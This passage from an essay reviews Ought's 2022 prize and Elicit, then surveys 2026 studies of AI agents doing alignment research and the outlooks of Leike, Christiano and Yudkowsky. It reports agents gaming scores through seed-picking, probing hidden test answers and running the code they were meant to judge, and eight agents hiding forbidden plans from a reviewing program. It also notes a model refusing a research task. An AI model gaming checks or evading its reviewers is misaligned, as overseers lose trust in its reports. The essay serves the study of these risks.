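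On papers Reppert and colleagues had held back for testing, accuracy at describing placebos rose from 25% to 65%. Accuracy at judging whether participants had stuck to a treatment rose from 53% to 70%, and accuracy on a set of questions about language-processing papers rose from 38% to 69%. The gains are large, but the baselines were simple, and 30% of answers were still wrong even on the task with the highest accuracy. Reppert and colleagues also cited other researchers' finding that models got about 40% of composite questions wrong even when they had answered every part correctly, so checking the parts doesn't guarantee that the final answer is right.

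The three tasks came from Elicit's work on literature reviews, which served many people in biomedicine, psychology and experimental economics. Answering questions about language-processing papers resembles the first example in Ought's prize announcement, but the contest's entries would have been hard to use with this method, which needs correct answers to compare against. Each entry had at most five worked examples, many of them debatable. With five examples, accuracy can only change in steps of 20 percentage points, so a developer could easily mistake luck for progress. Ought had expected to collect much more data for the best tasks, but there is no public sign that it did.

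### Elicit becomes a company

Ought (2023) announced on 25 September 2023 that it had spun off Elicit as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. A board of Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, none of whom had a conflict of interest in the new company, had decided to sell it Ought's intellectual property after an outside valuation. Most of the staff moved to Elicit, so Ought had few people left to finish the alignment dataset if it was still unfinished. Ought kept a stake in Elicit and expected to do very little for the next few years, though it might resume work if the company returned profits.

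The new company had raised $9 million. According to Elicit, more than 200,000 researchers used the tool each month, up from about 10,000 in August 2022. A new version could gather concepts from many papers, such as all the known effects of creatine. The company presented it as a tool for scientific research in general and mentioned alignment only as a field in which some of its investors had expertise. Neither organisation credited the prize when announcing the change.

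Elicit has since grown into a broad scientific search and review service. By 2026 it covered more than 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trial records, and had more than two million users in universities and industry. A basic version is free, and paid plans add research agents, which run longer searches on their own. The service is very different from a collection of tools for alignment researchers, although some of them presumably use it.

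In August 2022, an Ought staff member explained that users' needs and research goals sometimes conflict. An impressive research result may be useless to customers, and the best way to please customers may be to switch to a bigger model, which teaches nothing about alignment. The staff member imagined that making good choices about this would be harder "if we were a for-profit", which Elicit had become by September 2023.

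### Would a general research tool help alignment?

Ought thought Elicit could help alignment without serving alignment researchers. Stuhlmüller gave two reasons in a reply in *All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies*. First, Elicit tested whether systems made of understandable steps could keep up with systems trained end to end, and the answer matters regardless of what its users study. Second, Elicit would make AI more useful for work on AI policy and other important problems.

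Building a product also gave Ought the people it needed, users who cared about good reasoning and had real problems to apply it to. The staff hoped that other developers would copy the approach because it worked better, even if they didn't care that it was safer. They didn't recommend building a product to everyone, and one of them doubted that Ought would be building one if it were working on ELK.

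Yonatan Cale, a developer who questioned Ought at length in August 2022, asked why anyone would want to build a system that can plan its way through vague, complicated problems, since that is exactly what people fear. Ought replied that the danger comes from training a whole system on one feedback signal, which can't be used to tell an aligned model from one that is pretending to be aligned. It said Elicit's parts would be smaller, trained separately and given narrow jobs that people could check, such as deciding whether a paragraph states that a trial used a placebo.

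Cale was also worried that a collection of harmless parts might still pursue something its users hadn't meant. Ought hoped to know from the design, and not just from watching it perform, that the combined system was correct. Ought did not claim that Elicit was safe because it only gave advice, since for a sufficiently general AI there is little difference between advice and action. The 40% failure rate on composite questions is a reason for doubt, because it shows that correct parts can combine into a wrong answer even without bad intent.

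This exchange was about whether the system itself would be safe. Another questioner, Lorenzo Buonanno, asked about its effect on the rest of the world, particularly whether Elicit would speed up research on AI capabilities. Users reported saving one or two hours a week, or 2.5% to 5% of a 40-hour week. If capabilities researchers save as much time as alignment researchers, alignment doesn't advance relative to capabilities. Elicit's 2023 announcement listed OpenAI among the companies where people used the tool, which makes the concern reasonable but doesn't establish what they used it for.

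When asked a similar question about careless companies and armies, Stuhlmüller said that better reasoning should help them notice unintended consequences. The questioner remained uneasy, because powerful organisations often neglect risks they could have predicted, such as pandemics. Ought also promised to monitor how people used Elicit and to change its plans if the harm outweighed the benefit. That would help against obvious misuse, but a literature search for a capabilities paper looks much like any other.

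The prize addressed this problem more directly than Elicit did, because it asked for tasks that would help alignment more than capabilities. Stuhlmüller later took up a related idea, the "alignment windfall", a strategy that benefits a company immediately and the public in the long run. One candidate was AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's proposed AI scientist, which would build understandable models of the world but not act in it. Such a system could estimate the probability that another AI's next action would cause harm, and Stuhlmüller expected it to have other profitable uses if it worked.

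## Evidence since 2022 on whether AI can do such research

The earliest evidence came in June 2022, within weeks of the prize's deadline. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested whether language models could help people find flaws in a text. The team, which included Leike, one of the prize's organisers, trained OpenAI models to summarise one aspect of a short passage and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

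People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. In summaries written to mislead, they also found the intended flaw 50% more often. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. But Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the models' ability to explain flaws was catching up with their ability to detect them, so a model might detect that an answer was flawed but fail to identify the flaw.

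These models are now outdated, and the task was an easy case because a reader can check a criticism of a summary against the original passage in a few minutes. Most of the critique entries in Ought's contest had no passage to check against. OpenAI also released tens of thousands of human-written critiques, corrections and ratings, similar to the resource Ought had hoped to build for alignment research.

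### Supervising a stronger model

By 2026, researchers were asking whether AI could carry out whole research projects rather than write single critiques. In April, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, described a team of automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose, run and interpret alignment experiments with little human help. Leike, by then at Anthropic, was again a coauthor.

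The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels training examples, with many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the strong model to do as well as if the labels had all been correct. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future AI that knows more than they do. The measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

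(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% scores 0.75.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on a dataset of people's preferences between pairs of chatbot replies. Each copy could write code, train models, send predictions to a server that returned a score, and read the others' findings and code. The researchers gave each copy a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the data. Without these directions, the copies soon converged on similar ideas and made less progress.

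Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The agents started with the humans' code and had more time, since two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in only 112 hours. They could also submit as often as they liked to the server that held the test answers, so some of the 0.97 probably comes from keeping lucky results. But the gap is so large that luck probably doesn't explain most of it.

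Tests elsewhere gave mixed results. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which is within the noise, and they suspected they had set it up badly. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. Nobody has reported how the best method performs at that scale.

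The agents also gamed the measure in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher. On coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Others trained with many random seeds and kept the run that happened to score best. Some recovered hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught. Limiting the number of submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

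The agents gamed the outcome measure, as Ought had expected capable systems to do. But the study counts against Ought's preference for a fixed chain of steps. In development runs, agents did worse when the researchers prescribed a sequence of proposing, planning, coding and testing, because it pushed them into full experiments before they had done a quick check of whether an idea made sense.

One method tackled a problem resembling ELK, which Ought had used as an example. Without using any labels, it searched inside the strong model for a pattern of activity that tracks truth, then used that pattern to decide which of the teacher's labels to trust. Its score of 0.93 is useful, but the researchers could confirm the result only because they had the correct answers, which ELK assumes people don't have.

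### Correcting ten known failures

The August study was closer to the everyday work of correcting a model's behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the task of correcting ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, power seeking, inventing claims, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. The agents could train each method for about half an hour on one GPU and could not copy behaviour from a stronger model.

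For each test, the researchers measured how much of the distance from the model's original score to a perfect score the training had closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the distance to 1.0. The agents' target was the geometric mean of this progress over three to five tests, which is lower when progress is uneven. Closing 90%, 90% and 10% of the distance on three tests gives an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of only 43%, and making no progress on just one test gives an overall score of zero.

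Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed from 26% of the distance for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success. The figures were 82% for deception and 67% for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a further test that the agents had never seen. The gains persisted in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though these had at most 14 billion parameters.

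A separate audit used Petri, a tool in which one model invents situations, talks to the model under test and tries to provoke bad behaviour. The corrected models did better than the originals for almost every fault and conversation length. This is the more convincing check because the researchers had not used Petri to choose the methods. Petri also routinely does what Ward's 2022 entry on red-teaming proposed.

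Correcting each of the ten faults made the trained models worse at following instructions, and for five of the faults the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their samples were so small that they could detect only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. Each had already written a paper on one of the ten and had up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers never saw a result and could not revise their ideas, while the agents kept the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. In a more informative comparison, they started 30 runs from the human ideas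 and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so for problems like these, an experienced person's suggestion of where to start seems to add little.

The study also includes a small trial of Leike's 2022 proposal to build a system good enough to help align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received some but not most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and some 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten faults, against 72% for the released model. That version needed only about 2,400 training examples. But the agent was optimizing for the audit score, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks.

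### Choosing the next experiment

Both Anthropic studies let agents try hundreds of ideas. Large experiments are too expensive for that, so it matters whether a model can choose the right experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model being tested described an experiment but never wrote code. A fixed coding agent ran the experiment and reported back, and the model then decided what to try next. The budget was 40 hours on one H100, a chip for training AI.

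They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, to work under the same rules, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed roughly 17 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. This figure covers only seven tasks because the model refused one. The comparison otherwise favored the humans, because it compared their best attempt with the model's average over six. An average run cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert.

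The tasks had quick and reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts' efficiency. The experts had known the rule, though, and four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop. Models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from chance. Strong human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, but Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely did.

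Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the literature in any of the 540 submissions from models, or in any of the experts' submissions. Most of the people and most of the better models combined known techniques. Neither the people nor the models had to choose the problem, which is arguably where research judgement matters most.

If experiments take half of a project's time and everything else stays the same, running them 2.3 times as efficiently makes the project only about 1.4 times as fast, because the rest of the work becomes the bottleneck. The result is also relevant to Christiano's worry about which kind of research AI would speed up first. Most of the topics that Jaffe and Sherburn list, such as choosing training data and training language models, advance AI in general. Only one, defending models against hostile prompts, is plainly alignment work.

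### Tasks without a score

Perhaps three of the 24 entries from 2022 had results that a computer could easily score: finding inputs that make a model misbehave, recovering a training objective from a network, and recognising machine-written text. Most of the others needed a knowledgeable person to judge the output. Three tests from 2026 come closer to this second group.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, which resembles the entry on ranking research questions. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers' preferences on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. With so few pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about ten points either way.

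The human researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Baig and colleagues raised this to 77% by having them talk through their disagreements, then keeping only confident judgements and pairs with a clear difference in score. Leike's plan depends on ideas being easier to judge than to come up with, but at the proposal stage even experienced people can hardly agree on which ideas are better. In the April study, checking the agents' methods took the researchers much less time than inventing them would have, but a server had already measured how well each method worked.

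Finding a false assumption in an argument is harder to test. The closest measure comes from *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). The largest part of the index has 560 short texts defending positions on subjects such as philosophy and AI risk, and 1,461 arguments against them. A model rates each argument and is scored on how closely its ratings follow experts' ratings. The other parts test whether a model's opinions are logically consistent and how well it reasons about decisions involving copies of itself. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the whole index, against an estimated maximum of about 91, and scores had risen steadily since late 2024.

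Rating an objection is easier than thinking of one, so this doesn't show that a model could do what the 2022 entry on hidden errors asked for. But that entry's author expected thousands of false alarms for each discovery, and a model that rates objections well could discard most of them. A single researcher, Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, so a model could lose points for disagreeing with Cooper where Cooper is wrong, though other experts who rated some of the same arguments mostly agreed.

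The third test resembles Schiefer's entry on experiments that challenge an assumption. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* (2026) describes showing models only the main finding of each of four alignment papers and asking them to predict the other experiments. With 64 guesses each, the models together found all eight hidden experiments in one paper but only two of seven in another. A miss isn't necessarily a mistake, because sensible researchers might have run different experiments. One reader objected that four papers were too few and that better prompting might have produced better guesses.

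### What Leike, Christiano and Yudkowsky say now

When Anthropic published the April result, Leike (2026) accepted that it covers the easier part of the work, writing that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and that evaluating it takes research taste. The team had chosen weak-to-strong supervision because, if people could train a strong model well with only weak feedback, they could also train agents for the vaguer problems. *Can we safely automate alignment research* has a similar plan, in which automated research on problems that experiments can settle helps people automate conceptual research safely. The plan has become more credible since 2022 because agents can now do the first stage, but the failure on Claude Sonnet 4 is a reason to doubt that they have already found the method needed for the second.

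Christiano is more worried about time. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview from 16 November in which Christiano gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Christiano thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will work out the solution while they are rapidly improving AI. In 2022 Christiano gave the chance that this help would come too late as one reason for people to start early, and the interview suggests that this concern has grown.

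Yudkowsky has not softened his position. In August 2025 he coauthored *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which argues that building superintelligence with anything like today's methods would probably cause human extinction. Both Anthropic studies came later, but neither gives him much reason to change his mind. He had argued that an AI able to make a decisive difference to alignment would itself be dangerous. The agents of 2026 were useful, and people kept them under control, but they were correcting measurable faults in other models, most of them small.

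The agents' cheating is relevant to his concern, though Chen and colleagues confirmed it in only 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents just resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program reviewing it. None of the disguised plans ranked near the top. The researchers noted that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about agents that would.

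In these studies, people could also discard failures and try again. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* quotes a 2026 paper by Bowkis and colleagues on why developers may not be able to do that when deciding whether to release a new model. They make that decision only once for each model, and automated research indicating that the model is safe could pass extensive human checks and still be catastrophically wrong.
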